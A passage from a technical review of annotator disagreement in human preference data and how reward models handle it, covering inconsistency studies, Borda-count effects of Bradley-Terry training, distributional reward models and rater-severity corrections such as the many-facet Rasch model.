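| Safety | Whether to hold back on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to call a task impossible or attempt it | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
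| Refuse or refuse | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or mistaken answers | 14% | 24% |

One MultiPref prompt was about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Annotators compared a 356-word answer that listed six factors to consider with a 53-word answer that said it depends on the person. People who want a quick reply could easily choose differently from people who want advice.

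Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error, and that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements. If so, standard training should not treat dissenting votes as noise. Zhang and colleagues also show that standard reward models favour one response in a contested pair about as strongly as when annotators agree.

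The taxonomy identifies possible reasons for disagreement but does not show that they cause it. Its "errors" are mistakes in the answers, such as an invented fact that one annotator notices and another misses. It has no category for annotators who misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button, and a researcher could not detect these mistakes by reading the two answers afterwards. A researcher looking for a reason will usually find one, because almost any two answers differ in length or layout. To show that verbosity causes disagreement, researchers would need evidence that large differences in length are more common in contested pairs than in unanimous ones.

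The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement themselves. Three of them independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. Counting two labellers as agreeing only if they listed exactly the same causes, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping sets of causes, alpha was 0.68 and 0.62. The categories are usable, but the three still often disagreed about why a pair was contested.

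Annotators' explanations provide a partial check on the taxonomy. Wang and colleagues collected comparisons of the HelpSteer2 answers in 2024, asked annotators for written reasons, and used a language model to classify them. Only 5.9% of the reasons mentioned stylistic factors. This does not necessarily contradict the taxonomy, because the researchers counted verbosity and complexity separately and had told annotators to focus on substance. The reasons also cover comparisons in general, whereas the taxonomy covers only contested ones.

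Slips alone could produce a lot of disagreement. Suppose four annotators all prefer A, and each picks B by accident 10% of the time. They will be unanimous on about 66% of pairs (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) and split on the other 34%. That is close to MultiPref's 39%, although some of these splits would involve only slight preferences and wouldn't count as contested. A large share of contested pairs therefore doesn't prove that people want different things. Pairs with strong preferences on both sides are better evidence, since a careless click is less likely to explain them, but the surest test is to ask the same people again.

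### When people disagree with themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When their first preference was slight, they repeated it in only 17 of 29 cases (58.6%).

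A slip rate of 20% would produce the 68% figure (0.8² + 0.2²), if we ignore ties and assume every judgement is equally likely to be a slip. Two people with identical tastes would then also agree only 68% of the time. Slips are probably more common on close pairs than on clear ones, and ten people are too few to establish a general rate. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute most ordinary disagreement to lasting differences in taste, particularly when preferences are slight.

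Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political survey questions, asked at different times, were only weakly correlated. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference data contain similar "non-attitudes". They looked for them in PRISM's scores for chatbot answers and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

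They first searched for pairs of similar prompts scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. For PRISM they give two very different figures: 20% of 683 pairs in their main results, and 55% of about 44,000 pairs in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold. They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, which fits only the larger figure.

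Neither figure measures self-contradiction alone, because people who enter similar prompts may receive different answers and can reasonably score them differently. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM's main results, only 65 had identical prompts and identical answers. In 44 of those, the same model wrote both answers.

Those 44 cases are the clearest. The scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. One person saw the greeting "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by their likely cause:

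- They classed 25 as non-attitudes, where the content gave people nothing to have a preference about.
- Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. A neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
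- Four looked like confusion about the task, such as a high score for an answer that merely repeated the prompt.
- The last one involved a real but unsettled opinion about a political statement.

These labels are interpretations too. The researchers assigned them largely by asking whether the content could support a preference, so they predictably labeled all 18 cases of greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes. But someone could also score a greeting 50 on one occasion because there is little to like, and 100 on another because nothing is wrong with it. That person would be using the scale inconsistently, but might still choose consistently between two greetings. And because the researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency, the cases show how far people can contradict themselves but not how often they do.

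A prompt's wording can affect how harmful people rate it. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they judged to ask for the same thing in different words. The same person's scores for the two prompts were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 5% of cases for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, but in 24% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator scored the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. On average, people rated the first reactor prompt as 15 points more harmful than the second, so part of the gap was a shared reaction to the wording, which averaging over more annotators wouldn't remove.

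### Why traits barely predict inconsistency

If certain kinds of people were inconsistent, developers could screen for them. To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / variance expected in random sets of that person's scores

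A ratio near 1 means the theme did not affect how much the scores varied. The researchers then tried to predict the ratio from race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and several psychological measures. For the 97 annotators in this analysis, every effect was small and few came close to statistical significance. PRISM showed the same pattern.

One reason is that the stable differences between annotators were small, which left little to predict. In the PluriHarms model, about 11% of the variance left after accounting for traits was between annotators, while 51% was between themes and 37% was unexplained. An annotator could be consistent about one theme and erratic about another.

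The ratio doesn't measure only inconsistency, however. A theme includes both mild and severe prompts, so an annotator who carefully distinguishes between them will have more varied scores than one who gives them all 90. Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that inconsistent annotators are more permissive, but it could also arise because harsh annotators' scores cluster near the top of the scale, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

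### Demographic groups and individuals

Annotator traits that don't predict inconsistency may still predict preferences or labels. Much of the evidence comes from labelling offensive text rather than comparing chatbot answers. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), annotators labelled tweets as sexist or not. Differences between tweets explained 92% of the variance, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else. Gender and age had no significant effect. But compared with white annotators, Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of calling a tweet sexist, and Latino annotators had about half the odds.

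Differences between groups of annotators can look more certain than they are if an analysis treats every label as an independent opinion. Fifty labels from one strict person are weak evidence about a group, because they all reflect that person's strictness. *Who and What?* (2026) demonstrates this with POPQUORN, a dataset that records annotators' demographics. In the original analysis, Black annotators scored items 0.18 points higher than the reference group, with a standard error of 0.04, a highly significant difference. When the researchers let each annotator have a personal average, the estimate barely changed, to 0.19, but the standard error rose to 0.16 and the difference was no longer significant. The differences for Hispanic, white and non-binary annotators lost significance in the same way. These groups may still differ, but individuals within them varied too much for the data to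 establish it.

Annotators in the same demographic group can also agree with one another more than the full pool does. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a set of tweet annotations with an overall Fleiss's kappa of only 0.25. The dataset's creators found many demographic groups whose members agreed closely with one another and differed significantly from the majority. They call the analysis very preliminary, and with so many small groups, some will agree closely by chance.

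Even a reliable difference in average scores wouldn't show whether the groups see the answers differently or just use the scale differently. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, treat these as separate problems and propose measures of how well each group's scores track the severity of safety violations.

The broadest evidence on preferences between chatbot answers is the survey that Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran before building Community Alignment. They recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked a favourite from four answers to each. Most of the answer sets contrasted either secular with traditional values or self-expression with an emphasis on security. The researchers averaged each person's choices to place them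 on these two dimensions.

In every country, most people were near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. A country's average would therefore poorly predict any one citizen's preferences, and much of the disagreement would remain if one global reward model were replaced with one per country.

The survey probably exaggerates how much people's lasting preferences vary. The researchers generated three of the four answers with a model and curated them by hand to bring out differences in values, which ordinary pairs of answers may not do. Each person's position on a dimension also rests on few choices. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, or seven for each if evenly divided. Even if people had no preferences and chose at random among the three value-based answers, their positions after seven choices would have a standard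 deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

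## What does a reward model learn when its annotators disagree?

Standard training applies the same loss whether two annotators disagree because one made a mistake or because they want different things. But mistakes and real differences in preference affect the reward quite differently.

### Random error

Suppose a share p of annotators would choose answer A over answer B if nobody slipped, and slips flip a share e of the labels regardless of which answer they favour. The share of labels for A is then

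p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e = e + (1 − 2e) × p

If A would get 90% of the labels without errors (p = 0.9) and 20% of labels are wrong (e = 0.2), A gets 74% instead. The Bradley-Terry model converts a share into a reward gap of log(share / (1 − share)), so the gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. A still gets the higher reward as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Collecting more labels with the same error rate would make the estimate of 1.05 more precise but wouldn't restore the original gap.

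Flips compress large gaps more than small ones. When e is 0.2, even an answer that everybody prefers gets only 80% of the labels, so no gap can exceed 1.39. A 60% preference falls to 56%, and its gap shrinks less, from 0.41 to 0.24. But to identify the winner of a close pair with the same confidence, a developer needs about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels as without flips, or 2.8 times as many in this case.

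All of this assumes that annotators are equally likely to slip in either direction. When slips mostly favor one answer, they act as a shared bias and can reverse the majority preference. Suppose 60% of annotators would prefer an accurate answer to a fluent but wrong one if they checked the facts. If 30% of that group skip the check and pick the fluent answer, while only 5% of the other annotators slip the opposite way, the accurate answer gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 44% of the labels.

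### A majority against a stronger minority

Now suppose that annotators make no mistakes but want different things. For 60% of them, A is worth 1 point more than B. For the other 40%, B is worth 5 points more than A. If everyone picks their favourite, A gets 60% of the labels and the reward model learns to score A 0.41 higher than B. But B is worth 1.4 points more on average, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4.

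Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical case where this would hurt people. A company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, even though low-income customers badly need the information.

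Random error in annotators' choices can help the minority. If each annotator chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, people with a 1-point preference for A pick it only 73% of the time, while people with a 5-point preference for B pick it more than 99% of the time. A's share of the labels drops to 44%, and the learned reward now favours B, though only by 0.24, compared with 1.4 in average utility. Random error doesn't always help enough to change the result. If 80% have the mild preference and 20% the strong one, A gets 59% of the labels even though average utility still favours B by 0.2.

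*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the loss as distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility. In the 60/40 example, if each person's less preferred answer has a utility of zero, always giving B yields an average of 2.0 and always giving A yields 0.6. A policy that follows the error-free labels always gives A, so its distortion is 3.3. With Bradley-Terry choices, the labels favour B, and a policy that always gives the higher-reward answer has a distortion of 1, the best possible. The paper assumes noisy choices of this kind, and its worst-case bounds are much less pessimistic than the classic ones for error-free voters.

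Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that aiming for the highest average utility could be dangerous if it means catering to the people with the most extreme preferences. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) defend the average on technical grounds. Comparisons leave an unknown constant in each person's rewards. The data therefore can't determine which answer maximises the reward of the worst-off person, because that depends on the constants, but adding constants doesn't change which answer has the highest average.

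The intensity of annotators' preferences is also hard to measure. A reward model trained with squared error learns to predict the average rating, which in principle reflects intensity. But averaging gives extra influence to annotators who use more extreme scores without having stronger preferences.

### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is one example, and the instructions the annotator was following are another. They prove that standard training on comparisons with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count:

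Borda count(A) = average, over all answers B, of P(A preferred to B)

The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

The proof uses the fact that training adjusts each answer's reward until the model's predicted average win rate for that answer matches the rate in the data. Raising an answer's reward always raises its predicted win rate, so answers that win more often must get higher rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees a single best solution without changing the order of the answers.

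The theorem assumes unlimited data and a finite set of answers, with every pair equally likely to appear. It also assumes that the order of presentation doesn't matter and the model can give each answer any reward. Real datasets usually have one pair per prompt, and with only two answers the Borda count is a majority vote. The theorem covers only the order of the answers and doesn't guarantee that the gaps between their rewards mean anything.

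Random flips do no harm to this ranking. They turn every average win rate w into e + (1 − 2e) × w, which keeps the order. Differences in taste can do more damage, as an example from Shirali and colleagues shows. Three equally common types of reader judge summaries of three lengths:

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
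| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count, and the size of this reversal depends on how noisy readers' choices are. If readers always pick their favourite, medium beats each of the other two with two-thirds of the votes, which gives it a reward lead of 0.69. If their choices are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model, as Shirali and colleagues assume, medium wins only 50.3% of the time against either rival.

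Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its own number. Half the people value an option from 0.8 upwards at twice its number and the rest value it at nothing, so its average utility still equals its number. The Borda count ranks option 0.7, which wins 80% of its comparisons, above option 0.9, which wins 50% because half the people put it at the bottom. The learned utilities closely followed the Borda count rather than the average utilities.

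The ranking can also depend on the other answers in the dataset. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally common types of user disagree about two answers, and a third answer makes up 2% of the responses sampled for comparison. Raising its share to 4% reverses the learned order of the first two, even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's opinion of them. A developer who adds a new model's outputs to the comparison pool could therefore change how the reward model ranks the answers already there.

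Noisier judgement can also reorder the answers if it mainly affects close comparisons. With the three answers sampled equally, Shirali and colleagues halve every utility gap inside the choice model, which makes each user less decisive. The top answer changes even though the users' utilities stay the same. Flipping labels at a constant rate could never change the top answer.

Shirali and colleagues tested whether such reversals also occur with real data, using a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric car. From the answers, they estimated utilities for three political groups. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was each group's second or third choice, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. A modest change in how often each option appeared in comparisons was enough to produce a different Borda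 winner. However, ranking these survey options is very different from judging chatbot answers.

A Borda ranking also gives annotators an incentive to vote strategically. Someone who wants A to beat its close rival B can lower B's count by voting against B whenever it is compared with a clearly worse answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues take this incentive from voting theory and offer no evidence that annotators act on it.

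### What anonymous comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues give one set of conditions under which the ordinary method correctly ranks answers by average utility. If each answer's utility to a random person is its average plus an independent draw from one common distribution, the Borda order matches the order by average utility, except for some unusual distributions. Slips of judgement on individual answers might fit this description, but a taste for brevity doesn't, because it raises the utility of every short answer at once and lowers that of every long one.

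In general, an algorithm cannot tell from the labels alone which response has the higher average utility. In the 80/20 example, A wins 59% of the labels, but B's average utility is higher by 0.2. If everybody in another population slightly preferred A, by 0.35 points, they would also produce 59% for A under the Bradley-Terry model. An algorithm that receives only the labels must return the same ranking for both populations, so it will be wrong for one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this impossibility for people who always pick their favourite, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous model of choice.

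Knowing a little about who supplied which label can help. Shirali and colleagues study direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and has the same Borda problem. They approximate the share of labels for A as

σ(average gap) + ½ × σ″(average gap) × variance of the gap across people

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Ordinary DPO leaves out the second term. In the 80/20 example, the first term alone predicts that 45% of labels favour A. Adding the second brings the prediction to 52%, closer to the actual 59% but still short of it. Shirali and colleagues found that a stronger correction than their formula implies worked better in their experiments, possibly for this reason.

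The paper shows that anonymous comparisons can't give a reliable estimate of the variance. Two comparisons by the same annotator can, because stable tastes make one person's choices correlate, while independent slips don't. With labels from every type of user on every pair, training could find the best policy in the long run. But the paper's proposed loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and the paper proves that no loss that trains the policy directly can use the rest. A developer who wants to use all the data has to train separate reward models, which takes more computation and storage.

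Annotators could also be asked to rank three answers at once. If half of them rank a short answer above a medium one and a medium one above a long one, and the other half rank them in reverse, every pairwise vote splits evenly, as it would if everyone chose at random. Full rankings distinguish these cases, because the two camps produce only two of the six possible orders, while annotators choosing at random produce all six. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that such three-way feedback is necessary when the annotators' types are unknown. According to the summary of their result in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), pairwise labels can mix different groups' signals so that they can't be separated later, unless the data have some additional structure.

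### Reward gaps on contested pairs

These theorems describe idealised training, but Zhang and colleagues tested actual networks in *Diverging Preferences*. They trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets in which they had counted contested pairs, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label separately. They then tested the models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

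The Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 0.79 of being preferred when annotators agreed on a winner, and 0.66 when most called a tie. Training on every label lowered these averages to 0.67 and 0.58. The models still favoured one answer when most annotators saw no difference.

Zhang and colleagues wanted the reward gap between the two answers in a contested pair to be closer to the gap for ties. A model trained on HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings instead gave contested pairs an average gap of 1.22 points, compared with 0.86 for ties and 1.57 for pairs on which annotators agreed. Where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34, so a policy trained on these rewards would still have a clear incentive to favour one side.

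The second test measured whether a small reward gap could identify strongly contested pairs. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and training on every label made no useful difference. Scores this close to 0.5 don't show that contested pairs systematically get larger gaps. If strongly contested pairs were as common among MultiPref's 500 test pairs as in the full dataset, there would be about 55 of them, and sampling error alone would be around 0.04.

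One reason for the failure is that a reward gap near zero can mean either that annotators see no difference between the answers or that they are split. Another may be that the model scores each answer separately. If longer answers win on average, the model gives a much longer answer a much higher reward, even though annotators' tastes may diverge precisely when the difference in length is large.

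### Predicting a spread of scores

A reward model can instead predict two numbers for each answer, a mean m and a variance v. The mean says how much people value the answer on average and the variance says how widely their valuations differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues train such a model with

loss = −log Φ((m_chosen − m_rejected) / √(v_chosen + v_rejected))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It plays the part of σ in the Bradley-Terry loss, except that the gap is now divided by the combined spread. A second version predicts a probability for each value on a grid of possible utilities, so the distribution can take any shape.

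They tried both on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. Annotators had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the training data didn't show which criterion applied to each pair. In the mean-and-variance version, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in predicted utility when the model trained only on the helpfulness half, and 77% when it trained only on the harmlessness half. When it trained on both halves, the figure was only 53%, which indicates that the model had picked up the conflict between the two criteria.

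The spread also makes it possible to use a cautious reward, such as the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution, which penalises answers that some judgements rate very low. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of cases. The cautious reward from the grid version cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model. The improvement came entirely from the caution, because the grid version's average reward preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time. The conflict in this data was between two sets of instructions, which is probably easier to detect than differences in taste.

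Zhang and colleagues changed the loss to use more of the information in each label. Their model treats the difference between two rewards as a draw from a normal distribution and uses fixed thresholds to turn it into a label. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted shares of the five possible labels and the shares the annotators gave. The model also allows the two rewards to be correlated when many annotators call a tie.

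Two pairs of answers can have the same average difference of 0.5 in A's favour but different spreads of labels. If the standard deviation is 0.5, almost every label is a tie or a slight preference for A. If it is 2, about 31% of labels significantly favour A and 16% significantly favour B. A model that gives each answer a single reward would fit the same average in both cases and fail to capture how much more the annotators disagree in the second.

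For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict what share of annotators would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It flags an answer as divisive when it predicts many 1s and 5s.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
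| Mean and variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues' loss | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over scores 1 to 5 | not tested | not tested | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Detection improved to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2. This is only modestly better than guessing, because the models would still rank a contested pair as less contested than an agreed one more than a third of the time. The mean-and-variance models also had a small advantage, because the researchers tuned the weight on the spread using 500 other examples.

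Preference accuracy hardly changed. Predicting that annotators will disagree doesn't alter which answer most of them prefer. Accuracy was low partly because Zhang and colleagues checked the models against every annotator's label, and no model can match every label when annotators disagree.

The researchers also ran the score-distribution model on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. In 21 of them, the answers differed over whether to comply or refuse, and in 8 the prompt was underspecified. These prompts seem reasonable to flag, but the researchers didn't read low-ranked prompts for comparison, so it's unclear whether such cases are more common among the top-ranked ones.

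The predicted variance doesn't separate differences in taste from differences in severity or from carelessness, so high variance isn't proof of real disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately count irrational choices as hidden context alongside differences in taste.

### Why comparisons don't fix the mean and variance

Comparisons also cannot determine the scale of the means and standard deviations that a reward model learns. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B. A mean gap of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1 predicts that share, and so does a gap of 1 with a standard deviation of 4. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all predicted choices unchanged.

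A single multiplier for the whole dataset would be fairly harmless, because it would not change the order of the means, the order of the 1st percentiles or the share of explained variation. But annotators usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the labels allow the multiplier to differ between prompts. A larger predicted spread on a medical question than on a poem might then be no evidence that the medical question divides people more. Zhang and colleagues' fixed boundaries between ties, slight preferences and significant ones supply a unit, provided annotators use those words in much the same way.

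Fang and colleagues supply the unit with two anchors, which are quality thresholds that each answer either passes or fails. If an answer's utility is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, the probability that it passes a threshold t is Φ((m − t) / s). Two thresholds give two equations for the two unknowns. With z₁ and z₂ as the values of (m − t) / s that match the two pass rates,

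s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and m = t₁ + s × z₁

For example, if the thresholds are −1 and 1, an answer that passes the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 2. If it passed the lower threshold 98% of the time instead, its mean would still be 1 but its standard deviation would be about 1. The training loss adds a term for these pass-or-fail labels to the usual comparison term, whose target is the share of annotators who preferred each answer.

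The proof assumes that the pass rates reflect the same human utilities as the comparisons. In the experiments, however, the anchors came from an existing reward model or AI judges. The researchers took one overall score for each answer and placed the thresholds at fixed points in the distribution of scores. A single machine score doesn't directly measure how people differ, so the learned spread may partly reflect how the AI's scores vary between similar answers.

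The anchors improved accuracy on RewardBench. Among reward models built from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained on MultiPref, the one with anchors from the AI judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 80.4%, compared with 73.2% for a mean-and-variance model without anchors and 71.7% for Bradley-Terry. On PPE-P, which tests agreement with human preferences, the anchored model scored 58.2%, compared with 57.7% for the model without anchors and 59.3% for Bradley-Terry. With HelpSteer3 as the training data, the gain was about 5 points on RewardBench and about 1 point or less on PPE-P.

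The models without anchors had no access to the outside scores, so this extra information could explain much of the accuracy gain. A fairer test would give a Bradley-Terry model the same scores. Still, there is some evidence that the anchors do what Fang and colleagues intended, because adding them weakened the strong correlation between the predicted means and standard deviations. Half the anchor labels were enough to keep most of the accuracy gain.

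### One reward for each annotator

A developer can train several reward functions instead of describing disagreement with a variance. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) looks for a set in which the share of functions preferring A matches the share of annotators who do. It proves that a set of moderate size can come close to this match, and that halving the allowed error at most doubles the bound on the number of functions. The method doesn't require annotator identities, but the functions don't have to correspond to actual people. In the example of short, medium and long answers, a set with two opposed rankings and a set with all six possible rankings would match the votes equally well.

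If developers know which labels came from the same person, they can make the reward depend on that person. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer hidden variables for each user and feed them to the reward model along with the answer, so the same answer can get a high reward for one user and a low one for another. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work of this kind, including Poddar and colleagues', relied on simulated disagreements whose causes and frequencies the researchers had chosen. Simulated users with consistent, stable preferences are presumably easier to model than people who change their minds within three days.

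*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of different groups as separate objectives and looks for policies that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. In the 60/40 example, always giving A and always giving B both meet this condition, so someone still has to choose between them.

A model conditioned on the annotator and trained on ratings will also learn each person's severity along with their preferences.

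## How is severity measured in rating data?

A low average score is the simplest sign of a harsh annotator. Analysts can also calculate the standard deviation of each annotator's scores, which is small when the annotator stays near the middle of the scale, and the share of top scores, which is large when the annotator is lenient. Unless all annotators judged comparable outputs, these three measures partly reflect differences in the outputs.

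A grader's mean score can be a misleading measure of severity because it also depends on the ability of the examinees. In a chapter of the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), Thomas Eckes analysed essays from a test of German as a foreign language, which eighteen graders had scored on three criteria using levels from 2 to 5. Two graders had almost the same average, 3.45 and 3.48. Once Eckes allowed for the ability of the examinees each had graded, the averages became 3.15 and 3.94. The first grader was harsh but had stronger writers, and the second was lenient but had weaker ones.

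### Correcting scores by annotator

Centring subtracts each annotator's mean score from their ratings to correct for severity. Standardising also divides by the annotator's standard deviation, to correct for a tendency to favour the middle of the scale (centrality) or its ends (extremity). Centring assumes that all annotators received outputs of the same average quality, and standardising also assumes the same spread of quality. Random assignment makes both assumptions roughly true when each annotator rates many outputs.

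Suppose instead that one annotator rates outputs with qualities of 4 and 5, another rates outputs with qualities of 1 and 2, and both score every output correctly. Centring turns each pair of scores into −0.5 and 0.5. The output with a quality of 4 now ranks below the one with a quality of 2, although neither annotator was harsh or lenient.

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, warn that people's scoring habits are often too complicated to describe with one or two numbers per person, and that there may be too few scores to estimate even those. They quote John Langford, who tried correcting for these habits as programme chair of a machine-learning conference in 2012: "We experimented with reviewer normalization and generally found it significantly harmful."

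A mixed model estimates outputs and annotators together:

score = overall mean + output effect + annotator effect + error

If an annotator's outputs also got low scores from other people, the model attributes the low scores to the outputs. It usually treats annotator effects as draws from a normal distribution, which produces shrinkage. If the output effects are already known, the estimate for an annotator with n ratings is

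annotator effect = average gap × n / (n + error variance / annotator variance)

where the gap is the annotator's score minus what the output deserved. Say the error variance is 1 and the variance between annotators is 0.25. Somebody who scores a point too low on average gets an estimate of −0.5 after 4 ratings and −0.9 after 36. Shrinkage stops a few unlucky ratings from branding someone as harsh.

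The usual mixed model assumes that an annotator's severity is unrelated to the quality of the outputs they rate. If harsh annotators tend to get poor outputs, and few outputs have a second rating, the model will attribute some low scores to severity when they are due to quality, or the reverse. It also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and it can predict scores outside the scale.

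### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model avoids those last two problems by predicting the probability of each rating instead of the rating itself. A facet is anything that systematically affects the score, such as the output, the criterion or the annotator. For each step of the scale,

log(P(category k) / P(category k − 1)) = quality − criterion difficulty − severity − threshold for k

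The left side is the log odds, in logits, of the higher of two neighbouring categories rather than the lower. The threshold measures how hard it is to step from the lower category to the higher one.

The simplest case is a pass-or-fail label with the threshold and criterion difficulty both set to 0. The probability of a pass is then σ(quality − severity). An output with a quality of 1 passes 73% of the time with an annotator of severity 0, and 50% of the time with an annotator of severity 1. For an output with a quality of 4, the pass rates are 98% and 95%. The same difference in severity lowers the better output's pass rate much less, because almost every annotator passes it.

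On a scale from 1 to 3, the formula applies to each step in turn. If the thresholds are −1 and 1 and an output has a quality of 1, an annotator with a severity of 0 gives it a 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 6%, 47% and 47%, so the expected rating is 2.4. For an annotator with a severity of 1, the probabilities are 21%, 58% and 21%, and the expected rating is 2.0. Setting severity to the pool's average gives the rating expected from an annotator of average severity. Eckes calls this the fair average, and it is one kind of adjusted score.

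To fit the model, a program can start with guesses for all the qualities, difficulties, severities and thresholds and calculate the expected rating in every case. If an annotator's actual total is lower than the expected total, the program raises that person's severity. It corrects the other estimates in the same way and repeats the process until the actual and expected totals match. Missing ratings aren't a problem in themselves, because the program uses only the ratings that exist. Adding the same amount to every quality and every severity wouldn't change the expected ratings, so the analyst has to fix a zero point, usually by making the severities average zero.

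Each estimate has a standard error. In Eckes's data, the standard error was 0.15 logits for a grader with 204 ratings and 0.30 for one with 60. The Council of Europe chapter cites a rule of thumb of at least 30 ratings for each annotator or other element, and at least 10 for each category of the scale.

Even though the graders had trained extensively, their severities ranged from −2.24 to 2.40 logits. The harshest grader would rate an average essay 1.23 levels lower than the most lenient grader would. Adjusting for severity changed the final level of about one examinee in six.

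### Fit and separation

Severity says nothing about whether an annotator is consistent. Fit statistics measure this by comparing each rating with the model's prediction:

z = (actual rating − expected rating) / standard deviation the model predicts

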